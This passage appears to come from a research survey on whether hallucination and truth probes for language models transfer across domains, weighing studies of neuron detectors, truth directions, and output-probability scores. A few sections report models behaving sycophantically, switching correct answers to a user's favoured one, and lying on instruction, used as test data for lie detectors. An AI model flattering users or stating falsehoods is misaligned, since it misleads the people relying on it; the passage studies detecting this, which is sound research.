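In the science column, the detector trained on science scores 0.802, the one trained on legal questions scores 0.698, and the one trained on moral judgements scores 0.547, which is close to guessing.

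Detectors average 0.783 when tested on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 when tested on other domains. Vaddi and Vaddi describe the difference of 0.220 as a loss of about 28%. This understates the loss, because guessing would score 0.5. The detectors' advantage over guessing falls by 78%, from 0.283 to 0.063.

The gap is slightly wider without the code row and column, with averages of 0.823 on the training domain and 0.590 on other domains. Detectors do poorly on code even when they train on it (0.585), so their scores have little room to fall when they train on something else.

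### What a score below 0.5 means

Averaging over models hides some extreme results. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, the detector trained on code scores 0.210 on moral judgements, meaning it ranks a wrong answer as more suspect than a correct one only 21% of the time. A system that used this detector to withhold doubtful answers would mostly withhold correct ones, and would do better with no detector.

Reversing the scores would turn 0.210 into 0.790, so the detector carries information about moral judgements. But a developer must label some answers from the new domain to find out that the scores need reversing.

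Vaddi and Vaddi take such cells as evidence that some neurons accompany errors in one domain and correct answers in another, perhaps because they belong to several unrelated circuits. Results for single models complicate this explanation. The same transfer from code to moral judgements scores 0.651 in Llama and 0.662 in Qwen, and transfer from legal questions to moral judgements ranges from 0.256 in Phi to 0.779 in Nemotron. If code and morality generally had opposite error signals, the direction should be the same in most models.

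A more mundane explanation, label bias, would be consistent with this variation. The code and moral datasets both ask for one of two labels, and models often favour one. Suppose most of a model's errors on code are a wrong "yes", calling safe code vulnerable, while most of its errors on moral questions are a wrong "no". A detector that learned to distrust "yes" on code would rate the model's wrong moral answers as more reliable than its right ones. A model whose errors favoured the same label on both datasets would show no reversal. Vaddi and Vaddi don't break their results down by label, so this remains a guess, but it is easy to check.

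Chance also affects the scores, because the test sets are small. With 66 moral judgements split evenly between right and wrong, a detector that guesses would score between about 0.36 and 0.64 in 95% of tests, so 0.210 is unlikely to be due to chance. Llama's moral test set has only 26 examples, which widens the range to 0.27 to 0.73. The detector trained on trivia scores 0.876 there, higher than the 0.805 of the detector trained on moral judgements, but the sample is too small to support a theory based on either score.

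### Does the matrix measure subject?

The six datasets differ in task and answer format as much as in subject. In the financial set, a model counts as hallucinating if it labels a neutral sentence positive, even though it has got no fact about finance wrong. A detector trained on that set learns to predict misclassified sentiment, and there is no strong reason to expect it to recognise a wrong answer about history.

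The best transfer in the matrix is between legal and science questions (0.698 one way and 0.722 the other). Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both subjects require structured reasoning. But these are also the only two multiple-choice datasets, so both detectors may be picking up signs of a badly chosen option. The TriviaQA results also suggest that answer format may matter. TriviaQA is the only dataset with free-text answers, and it has the largest drop, from 0.861 for the detector trained on it to an average of 0.536 for detectors trained on other datasets.

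Moral judgements and code also share a format, yet detectors hardly transfer between them. This is only weak evidence that format doesn't explain everything, because there is so little signal for code in the first place. Separating the effects of format and subject would require testing detectors on legal questions with free-text answers, or science questions with two labels.

The explanation that each domain has its own neurons has further problems. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a detector on the same domain with a different random seed, on average only 47% of the neurons selected in either run were selected in both. An L1 penalty tends to keep one of several neurons that carry similar information and drop the others, so two domains could yield different neurons even if the underlying signal were the same.

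Vaddi and Vaddi also tested whether the neurons cause errors. They multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 while three of the models answered 200 new questions per domain. Switching the neurons off changed the error rate within a domain by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by 0.06, but neither change was statistically significant. The neurons are associated with wrong answers but do little to cause them, as Vaddi and Vaddi acknowledge. This result weakens the paper's warning that suppressing the wrong neurons could increase errors in another domain, since suppressing them had almost no effect in any domain.

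The average loss is much better supported than any of these explanations. A robustness check in the paper's appendix gives noticeably different scores for individual detectors. For example, Llama on finance scores 0.890 in the main matrix but 0.662 in the appendix, with a 95% interval of 0.529 to 0.777. But the mean over all 30 within-domain scores is 0.793 in the appendix, close to the 0.783 in the main results, and all five models show a gap of at least 0.16. A sparse neuron detector trained on trivia is likely to be nearly useless on sentiment or code.

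### Smaller changes, smaller losses

Detectors lose much less when the task stays fixed. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked models each trivia question six times and kept the questions that a model always answered correctly. Placing a new instruction before each question then made the models err on roughly 4% to 6% of the TriviaQA questions they had known. There were four sets of instructions: requests for strict accuracy, imitations of a hesitant user, descriptions of a weak student called Bob who only needs to pass a test, and text resembling everyday prompts. When instructed to be truthful, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

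The researchers trained a linear probe on Llama's errors under one kind of instruction and tested it on the others. It performed within 5% of a probe trained on the test instruction, even though models often made different errors under different instructions. Of the questions that a model missed under either of two instructions, it missed only 29% to 47% under both. The test is still easy, since the subject, task and answer format stay the same. The questions also come from one pool, so unless the split prevents it, a probe may be tested on questions that were in its training data under another instruction.

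*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) transfers a probe between two mathematics datasets, so it tests a change in difficulty rather than subject. The probe predicts whether a model's reasoning will end in a correct answer, so that a system can abstain. The datasets are GSM8k, which contains school mathematics, and OlympiadBench, which contains competition problems. Each transfer kept the threshold from the training dataset. On OlympiadBench, a probe trained on GSM8k nearly matched one trained on OlympiadBench. A probe transferred from OlympiadBench to GSM8k lost slightly more.

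Han and colleagues trained their long-form probes on claims from LongFact, a collection of prompts on many topics, and tested them on claims from biographies. AUROC ranged from 0.726 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.758 for Llama 3.1 405B. They label these results in-domain, although the topics changed. They report no score for a probe trained on biographies, so the experiment can't show how much the change of subject lowered AUROC.

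Han and colleagues measured how well a probe works on text written by a different model. They ran the other model's claims through the open model that the probe was trained on, so the method also works when the other model is closed. On claims by GPT-4o-mini, the AUROC was 0.625 with the 3B model and 0.708 with the 405B model, about 0.10 and 0.05 lower than on those models' own claims. Within the Llama family, the loss was smaller or absent. The probe for the 8B model scored 0.741 on that model's own claims and 0.767 on claims by the 405B model. These scores are for different claims, some of which may be easier to judge, so a higher score doesn't mean that the probe is better at judging the larger model's text.

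Han and colleagues use claims that are all self-contained and end in a punctuation mark, which probably helps with both changes. They partly credit this uniform format for the success of such simple probes. In effect, it removes the change of format before the claims reach the probe.

### When the task changes

*ICR Probe* reports moderate losses when detectors move from one dataset to another. AUROC fell by an average of 8.61% for the paper's own detector, which tracks how the hidden state changes between layers, and by 10.18% for SAPLMA. It fell by 11.67% for semantic entropy probes, which learn to predict semantic entropy from the hidden state. Each of these losses is at most about half the one Vaddi and Vaddi found.

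Detectors tend to lose more performance when the task changes. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) trained probes to spot text that departs from a given source, and found that they did not transfer from one task to another. The paper suggests that each probe may have learned features specific to its task or dataset, in which case training on many tasks could help.

But a shared task doesn't guarantee good transfer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on RAGTruth and tested them on HaluEval, two collections of text with labelled hallucinations. On question answering, the AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943, which for three of four models was higher than on RAGTruth itself, perhaps because HaluEval's answers are easier to judge. On dialogue, which RAGTruth lacks, it was 0.682 to 0.804. It was lowest on summaries, at 0.643 to 0.704, even though RAGTruth contains summaries.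 This was 0.10 to 0.17 lower than on RAGTruth's own summaries. Two datasets can cover nominally the same task but differ in the length of the texts, how the errors arose or the labellers' standards.

### The missing experiment

MMLU, an exam whose 57 subjects all use the same four-option format, could allow a cleaner test of how changing the subject affects a detector. One detector would be trained only on other subjects, and a second on the same number of questions, including some from the test subject. Both would be tested on the same new questions from that subject. Subjects would still differ in other ways, because some require calculation and models make more errors in some than in others.

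No published study appears to have compared factuality detectors trained with and without a topic on the same sentences from that topic. Azaria and Mitchell's experiment comes closest, and completing it would take little work. One would hold out some of each topic's sentences, train one probe with the rest of that topic and another without it, and test both on the held-out sentences. For now, the best estimate is that a change of topic alone lowers accuracy by less than about 15 points, but it comes from a single model with 6.7 billion parameters, tested on sentences built mostly from templates.

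## Do different domains share one internal signal of truth?

Different domains probably share part of an internal signal of truth, but part of the signal is also specific to each domain, and a probe trained on a single domain relies heavily on that specific part. Data from other domains can help a detector with a new one only if a shared part exists, in which case training on several domains should bring a probe closer to it.

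### What a truth direction is

A truth direction is a vector $\theta$ along which the hidden states of true and false statements separate. A linear probe scores a hidden state $h$ by the dot product $\theta^\top h$, which should be higher for true statements than for false ones. Two hidden states get the same score if the difference between them is at right angles to $\theta$.

The simplest way to find such a vector is to average the hidden states of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

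$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call a probe built this way a mass-mean probe. Logistic regression can find a different direction because it adjusts to cancel out other features that vary in the training data. This adjustment reduces errors on the training source but may not help on another.

A model makes a factual error, as opposed to a lie, when it answers a question wrongly, perhaps because it never learned the fact. It lies when it outputs something false even though it would answer correctly under neutral conditions. Many studies of truth directions have the model read ready-made sentences that it can easily judge, rather than examining its errors or lies. A direction that separates the true sentences from the false ones may not separate the model's own correct answers from its mistakes, because the model may represent a mistake as true.

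### Evidence from ready-made sentences

Marks and Tegmark studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built datasets of template sentences about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and added larger, more varied collections from earlier work.

To choose which hidden states to examine, they gave the 13B model a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced one hidden state at a time with its counterpart from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far each replacement moved the model from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Replacing those at the end of the sentence, including the one at the full stop, had a strong effect, so they looked for truth directions there.

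A probe can appear to detect truth when it is detecting likely text. For the city sentences, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log-probability that the 70B model assigned to the sentence. Inserting "not" changed the correlation to −0.63, because the model still gives France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A direction that tracked only likelihood would therefore tend to score false negated sentences above true ones. Marks and Tegmark found that the axis separating true from false city sentences also separated true from false statements in several other datasets, but that such axes aligned "often, but not always".

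Number comparisons were an exception. In the 13B model, true and false sentences of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y". In the 70B model, both forms separated along a common direction. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which checks published probing results against simple baselines, lists accuracies of 0.07 for the 13B model and 0.55 for the 70B model when a mass-mean probe was trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than". The reversal disappeared with scale, but accuracy was still barely above guessing. A classifier given only the wording scored 0.00, presumably because the same pair of numbers makes one sentence true and the other false.

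In *Truth is Universal*, published in 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explain the trouble with negation by means of two directions. They approximate the hidden state of a sentence about topic $i$ as

$$\hat{a} = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of sentence, while $t_P$ reverses when the sentence contains "not". A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative sentences would learn the direction $t_G + t_P$. Among negated sentences, truth lies along $t_G - t_P$, so the probe's success there depends on

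$$(t_G + t_P)^\top (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

If the two directions have equal length, the probe performs at chance on negated sentences. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe ranks false negated sentences above true ones, which fits Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that a probe's accuracy on negated facts fell below 50%. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences allows a probe to isolate $t_G$.

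In Llama 3 8B, $t_G$ separated true from false sentences with an AUROC of 0.98 across both kinds of sentence. When Bürger and colleagues held out one topic at a time, logistic regression correctly classified 94.6% of the sentences on that topic. SAPLMA had averaged 71% and 83% on held-out topics, though with older models and partly different data.

The same experiments also revealed topic-specific signals. After the researchers removed both $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the hidden states, a probe could still separate true from false sentences about cities, but the direction it learned no longer worked on other topics.

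Transfer also depends on which layer a probe is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on affirmative facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated facts was close to 0. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same sentences handled negation well. A developer who picks a layer by its score on the training domain could therefore choose one that transfers badly.

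In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe one way a shared direction could arise. They trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements appeared with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. A model can better predict what comes next in such text if it represents whether the text has been true so far. Their model first memorised individual facts and only later came to separate true from false linearly. This mechanism requires the model to have learned the facts, so it gives no reason to expect a signal when a model gets a question wrong because it never learned the answer.

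### Evidence from models' own answers

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested whether a shared direction exists for answers that models generate themselves. They put questions from seven datasets to three open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters and had another language model judge the answers. They then trained one linear probe per dataset, in most cases on the hidden state at the token that ends the answer. The main results come from Qwen 2.5 7B.

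Probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, all of which test general factual knowledge. They transferred poorly to or from biology questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

The researchers compared probes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, but the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a cosine above 0.7. Pairs with a higher cosine tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59. When the researchers used an L1 penalty to set most weights to zero, most pairs shared less than 15% of their remaining dimensions. As with Vaddi and Vaddi's neuron detectors, such a small overlap is only weak evidence of separate signals.

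The word "orthogonal" in the title is too strong for these figures. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional hidden states would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so even a value of 0.2 indicates considerable overlap.

Azizian and colleagues also trained probes on six datasets and tested them on the seventh. These probes did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh dataset itself. The best weighted combination of the six separate probes also did substantially worse, and a more flexible detector made up of 16 small networks did no better. Azizian and colleagues conclude that language models have several geometries of truth, which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

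Poor transfer also made it hard to set a safe threshold. Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers in a dataset it had not been trained on. With the default threshold, probes accepted 34% on average and at least 69% in a fifth of cases. The strictest correction the team tried reduced the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

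### A simplified model

Simple arithmetic shows how a shared signal could exist and still produce results like these. The following example and its numbers are invented for illustration.

In domain $k$, the hidden states of correct answers centre on $s + d_k$ and those of wrong answers on $-(s + d_k)$. The vector $s$ has length 0.5 and is the same in every domain, while $d_k$ has length 1 and is specific to domain $k$. All these vectors are at right angles to one another, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

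Let $w$ be a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and let $m = w^\top(s + d_k)$ be the projection of the correct answers' mean on it. Correct answers then have scores with mean $m$ and variance 1, and wrong answers have scores with mean $-m$ and variance 1. The difference between a random correct score and a random wrong one has mean $2m$ and variance 2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

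$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2m}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(\sqrt{2}\,m)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

With enough data from domain 1, a linear probe learns the direction $s + d_1$, whose length is $\sqrt{0.25 + 1} = 1.118$. In domain 1, $m$ is also 1.118 and the AUROC is $\Phi(1.58) = 0.94$. In a new domain, only $s$ overlaps with the probe's direction, so $m$ falls to $0.25/1.118 = 0.224$ and the AUROC falls to $\Phi(0.32) = 0.62$.

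A probe trained on ten pooled domains learns $s$ plus the average of the ten domain parts. Because those parts point in different directions, their average has length 0.316, and the probe's full vector has length $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.1} = 0.592$. On each of the ten domains, $m$ is 0.592 and the AUROC is 0.80. On a new domain, $m$ is $0.25/0.592 = 0.423$ and the AUROC is 0.72. As the number of training domains grows, the probe's direction approaches that of $s$, for which $m$ is 0.5 and the AUROC is 0.76.

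| Training domains | AUROC on a training domain | AUROC on a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| No limit | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Pooling therefore improves accuracy on unseen domains but lowers it on known ones. In the model, every domain has plenty of data. With only a few labelled answers per domain, pooling might also help on known domains, because a probe could estimate the shared part more accurately.

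Azizian and colleagues' results rule out a single direction that serves every task equally well, but the simplified model shows that they don't rule out a weaker shared one. In the model, two single-domain probes have a cosine of only 0.2, although every domain contains $s$. The best combination of six such probes scores 0.71 on a seventh domain, far below the 0.94 of that domain's own probe. Azizian and colleagues also found that adding up the weights of separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the datasets, and took this as a sign of orthogonality. In the model, the two procedures give exactly the same direction, and that direction includes the shared part.

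With the chosen numbers, the model predicts that pooling lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.81, but their probe trained on all seven datasets scored only slightly below the specialised ones. The drop shrinks as the signals get stronger. If $s$ and all the domain parts were three times as long, a probe trained on ten domains would score 0.99 on each of them, compared with almost 1.00 for a specialised probe. On a new domain, it would score 0.96, compared with 0.83 for a probe trained on a single domain.

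### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that truth directions range from general ones to ones that work in a single domain, and that all of these coexist in the same hidden states. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of truth:

| Type | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
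| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
| Ethical | A description of an action, with a correct judgement of whether it is wrong. |

Each of the first four types has about 1,200 statements, half of them false. A language model wrote these statements, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand. The ethical set contains 4,000 short examples from an existing dataset.

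Probes scored above 0.95 on new examples from their own training domain, and a probe trained on any of the five types also worked well on the other four. For example, one trained on definitional truths had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. This is good evidence that different subjects share a signal, but again only for ready-made statements. For most statements, Ying and colleagues collected the hidden states by inserting the statement as the model's reply to "Please tell me a fact", so the wrong statements were not the model's own mistakes.

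They then studied lies, starting with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user. They recorded a model's answers to multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, then asked the questions again with a biography of a user who had expert credentials and favoured a particular answer. If the model abandoned its original answer for the user's, the new answer counted as a lie. Probes trained on the five types of truth scored only about 0.55 on this dataset.

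The label there depends on whether the model changed its answer, which is not the same as making a factual error. But the result was much the same when Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, where switching to a different answer suggested by the user is also a factual error. A detector trained on plain facts could therefore miss errors that a model makes under pressure from a user.

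Their second set of lies used the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", followed by true and false sentences from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset. Because the user expects false statements after this instruction, a true statement counts as the lie. Probes trained on the five types of truth again scored about 0.55. A probe trained on these inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the ordinary types of truth, well below chance.

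That low score is at least partly due to the labels, because true statements are labeled as lies in the training data. A probe that had learned factual truth with the sign reversed would score close to 0, so 0.28 suggests a partial reversal. The score is not evidence that two subjects have opposite signals of factual error.

Some lies are easier to detect than others. Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier on simple statements and tested it on role-playing scenarios, such as one in which an estate agent denies a termite problem. It distinguished 49 lies from 55 truthful replies with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The prompt mentions the termite problem, but when a model gets a trivia question wrong, the correct answer isn't in the prompt.

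A lie detector may also transfer because of how researchers set up the experiment. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject perfectly separated lies from honest answers on other subjects. But all the lies used the same prompt template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

### Does success on every domain prove a shared signal?

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains, including both kinds of lie, and it did well on each. They conclude that a general direction exists even where probes trained on one domain fail on another.

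Joint training alone can't establish this conclusion, because the probe was tested on new examples from its training domains. If the domains shared nothing ($s = 0$ in the simplified model) and each domain part had length 5, a probe trained on ten pooled domains would still score 0.99 on each of them, but 0.50 on an eleventh. Ying and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that their general directions are combinations of specific ones. The successful transfer between the five types of truth is better evidence, but there is no equivalent result for the lies.

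The joint probe can't be a pure detector of factual truth either, because it has to rate a true statement as honest after a normal request and dishonest after the instruction to pretend. A developer who wants to catch factual errors should therefore not add inverted lies to the training data under their original labels.

The evidence for domain-specific directions is more direct. Ying and colleagues removed a series of general and partly shared directions from the hidden states, then trained new probes on single domains. Most of these probes still worked on their own domain but performed close to chance elsewhere. Removing the signal for one type of truth harmed transfer between some of the remaining domains but not others. From this pattern, they estimated that much of the signal lies in directions shared by three to six domains.

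Training can also change how close the domains lie to one another. Probes trained on four of the types of truth (all but the ethical one) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for 70B and 0.59 for 8B. Two Qwen models showed a similar decline, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

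### Why ordinary cosines can mislead

In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The absolute cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.08. If noise were equal in every direction, an overlap this small couldn't lower the score below about 0.43.

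Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and ordinary cosine similarity ignores this. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison of two probes $w_A$ and $w_B$ by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data, which records how much the hidden states vary in each direction:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

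The Mahalanobis cosine similarity compares two probes after weighting each dimension by its variance in the test data. For example, probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If the test data have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, the weighted cosine is 0.83, because the data hardly vary along the dimension where the probes' weights have opposite signs.

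Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. The higher figure is less surprising given that the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe separates true from false almost perfectly, a probe with highly correlated scores must do well too. The weighted cosine helps explain a transfer result, but it can't replace a test with labels, because computing it requires a probe trained on the new domain. A developer with the labelled data to train that probe could measure transfer directly.

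### Transfer that works in one direction

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found a large asymmetry between TriviaQA and MNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They had Gemma 3 27B answer each question, then showed it its answer and asked it to reply "Y" if the answer was correct and "N" if it wasn't. They used a linear probe to predict this reply from the hidden state at the line break just after the answer.

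The probe therefore predicts whether the model labels its own answer as correct, which may differ from whether the answer is correct. On TriviaQA, the model labeled 68% of its wrong answers as correct. Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model's second answer, which it gave after labeling the first, was correct. The table gives the AUROC for both predictions.

| What the probe predicts | Within TriviaQA | Within MNLI | TriviaQA to MNLI | MNLI to TriviaQA |
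|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict on its first answer | 0.986 | 0.868 | 0.587 | 0.934 |
| Whether the second answer is correct | 0.891 | 0.697 | 0.560 | 0.549 |

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the MNLI probe for the verdict learned a general signal that is also present in TriviaQA, while the TriviaQA probe learned one too specific to trivia. The ordinary cosine between the two probes was 0.132, which can't explain the asymmetry because it is the same in both directions of transfer. With equal noise everywhere, that cosine would have given scores of about 0.56 on MNLI and 0.61 on TriviaQA. The weighted cosine can differ between the two directions of transfer because it depends on the test data. Two datasets are too few to show which property of MNLI made it the better source of training data.

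The second row of the table is more relevant to a factuality detector, and it does not show the asymmetry. Each correctness probe worked within its own dataset but did only slightly better than guessing on the other.

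## Do output-side signals transfer better than activations?

When answers are short, untrained scores such as MSP usually beat probes in a new domain. This seems to be because they are untrained, not because they use the model's output, since classifiers trained on output features can also fail in a new domain. When answers are long, MSP does no better than guessing, and probes do little better outside their training domain.

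### The argument from scale and dimension

The Factoscope paper claims that signals from a model's output distribution depend less on the subject matter than its activations do. Two properties of probabilities could explain why.

Output-side signals might transfer better partly because probabilities have the same scale, from 0 to 1, in every domain. Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies with which tokens follow one another in text, so an answer with a probability of 0.9 should be right more often than one with 0.4, in chemistry as well as in history. The values in a hidden state have no such fixed meaning, so a probe has to learn from its training data how they relate to correctness. But a model's probabilities describe how likely a text is to appear, which matches how likely it is to be true only where most of the training text was right.

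Output-side signals can also have far fewer dimensions than activations. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, while a summary of the output may have fewer than ten, so a classifier trained on the summary has less room to overfit.

This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a classifier can overfit in two ways. It can fit noise, in which case it also does badly on new examples from the training source, and more data helps. Or it can learn a real pattern that exists only in the training domain, such as a language model's tendency to name the same few countries when it is wrong about athletes. The detector then does well on new examples from that domain, and training on more data from the same source makes it fit the pattern more closely. Only the second kind of overfitting explains why a detector does well on its own domain and badly elsewhere, and it can occur even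 in a classifier whose only input is answer length.

The argument also applies differently to untrained scores than to classifiers trained on output features. MSP has no training domain, so the choice of training data can't make it worse, though it can still work better on some questions than on others. A classifier that combines MSP, entropy and answer length learns its weights from its training data, and those weights may not suit other domains.

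### MSP against probes on short answers

Stacey and colleagues compared MSP with eleven trained detectors in ProbeDrift, the evaluation framework behind their ladder of five settings. Seven read hidden states or attention, and the other four are hybrids that also use MSP. They trained each detector on 1,800 examples. The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

The short-answer tests were SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA (conversational questions about a passage). Their reference answers average 1.5 to 2.5 words. The researchers graded answers with AlignScore, a model that estimates how far a text agrees with a reference. The table gives the average PRR over the three tests for two of the detectors: SAPLMA on the middle layer, the strongest pure probe under most shifts, and a hybrid called HUQ-SATMD.

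| Training data | SAPLMA, Llama | HUQ-SATMD, Llama | SAPLMA, Gemma | HUQ-SATMD, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training questions | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Nine other datasets (leave-one-out) | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Three sets of summaries | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| SamSum (summaries of chats) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

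MSP scored 0.57 for Llama and 0.64 for Gemma. Eleven trained detectors were compared with it in four out-of-distribution settings on both models, and only one of the 88 results was better than MSP's. That was HUQ-SATMD's score of 0.59 for Llama in the leave-one-out test.

That exception is weak evidence about activations. HUQ-SATMD measures how far an answer's hidden states lie from those in the training data, uses MSP when the answer is similar to that data, and mixes in its own score when it isn't. Its lead of 0.02 also depends on the grading method. When Stacey and colleagues graded answers by exact match with the reference, MSP led 0.69 to 0.66.

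The result also holds for untrained scores other than MSP. Eight of the nine untrained scores tested had an average PRR above 0.5 on short answers for both models, which is higher than SAPLMA scored in any out-of-distribution setting.

MSP outperforms probes in a new domain partly because probes have little advantage over it to begin with. Even with training data from the test source, SAPLMA beat MSP by only 0.06 for Llama and trailed it by 0.06 for Gemma. For short answers like these, a developer gains little from training a probe and risks a large drop in performance if the domain changes.

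The size of that loss is uncertain because the main results use one random seed. Repeating the Llama experiment with five seeds on only three test sets lowered SAPLMA's average from 0.36 to 0.31 in the leave-one-out test and from 0.30 to 0.22 after training on summaries. The table may therefore slightly overstate the probe's performance.

The settings also can't be ranked cleanly by their distance from the tests. SAPLMA did worse after training on medical questions than after training on summaries, although the medical questions share the task with the tests. MedQUAD differs from trivia in both subject and length, since its reference answers are passages from health websites. The gap was widest on CoQA, where SAPLMA for Llama scored 0.03 after training on MedQUAD and 0.33 after training on summaries. CoQA and summarization both give the model a text to work from, which may matter more than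 whether the prompt contains a question.

### How much of a probe's transfer do logits explain?

An earlier experiment suggested that much of probes' apparent transfer is no better than what the logits already provide. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested every pairing of ten datasets on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The datasets covered factual questions, common sense, mathematics and the sentiment of film reviews.

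Their linear probes read the hidden state at the tokens of the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The baseline was the lowest logit among those tokens. The probes were clearly better when the test data came from the same dataset as the training data. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the probe had an AUROC of 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.92 on mathematics, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the logit score.

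On other datasets, most probes had an AUROC above 0.5 but scored little better than the logit score on the same test data, so their results are weak evidence for a shared signal of truth. The main exceptions were transfers between datasets that call for similar skills. Probes transferred successfully among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles, which all require a model to recall facts, and among several tests of common sense.

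The measure of transfer was generous to the probes. Orgad and colleagues reported

$$\max(\text{AUROC},\; 1 - \text{AUROC})$$

so that a signal with its sign reversed would still count as a signal. A probe that scored 0.30 on a new dataset would appear as 0.70, so the measure hides reversals like those that Vaddi and Vaddi found in single models. The measure can't fall below 0.5, and chance alone pushes it higher. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, a detector that guesses would average about 0.53. Orgad and colleagues also chose the layer and token that worked best on each test dataset, which a developer without labels from the new domain couldn't do. Since both choices help the probes, their failure to beat the logit score is all the more convincing.

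But the subtraction doesn't establish that probes and logits carry the same information, because two detectors can both score 0.75 and catch different errors. Orgad and colleagues infer that the probes probably transfer because of information that the logits also contain, but testing this would require comparing a combination of the two with the logits alone.

### Long answers

MSP loses its advantage when answers run to several sentences. Stacey and colleagues tested this on two sets of news summaries and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, where the reference texts average 21 to 54 words. MSP had a PRR of −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma, while the averages of the other eight untrained scores lay between about 0 and 0.10.

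SAPLMA reached 0.32 for both models when trained on data from the test source, but only −0.05 to 0.12 when trained on other data. A probe trained on the test source was much better than the untrained scores, but no detector transferred well.

Part of this failure may come from the grading. One of the researchers compared pairs of outputs and recorded which was better. AlignScore's agreement with these choices, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.84 on SciQ and TriviaQA but only 0.32 on XSum, one of the sets of news summaries. With GPT-5 as the judge, SAPLMA's out-of-distribution scores for Llama rose to between 0.08 and 0.14, which is above chance but far below the 0.33 it reached on its own domain.

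### Classifiers trained on output features

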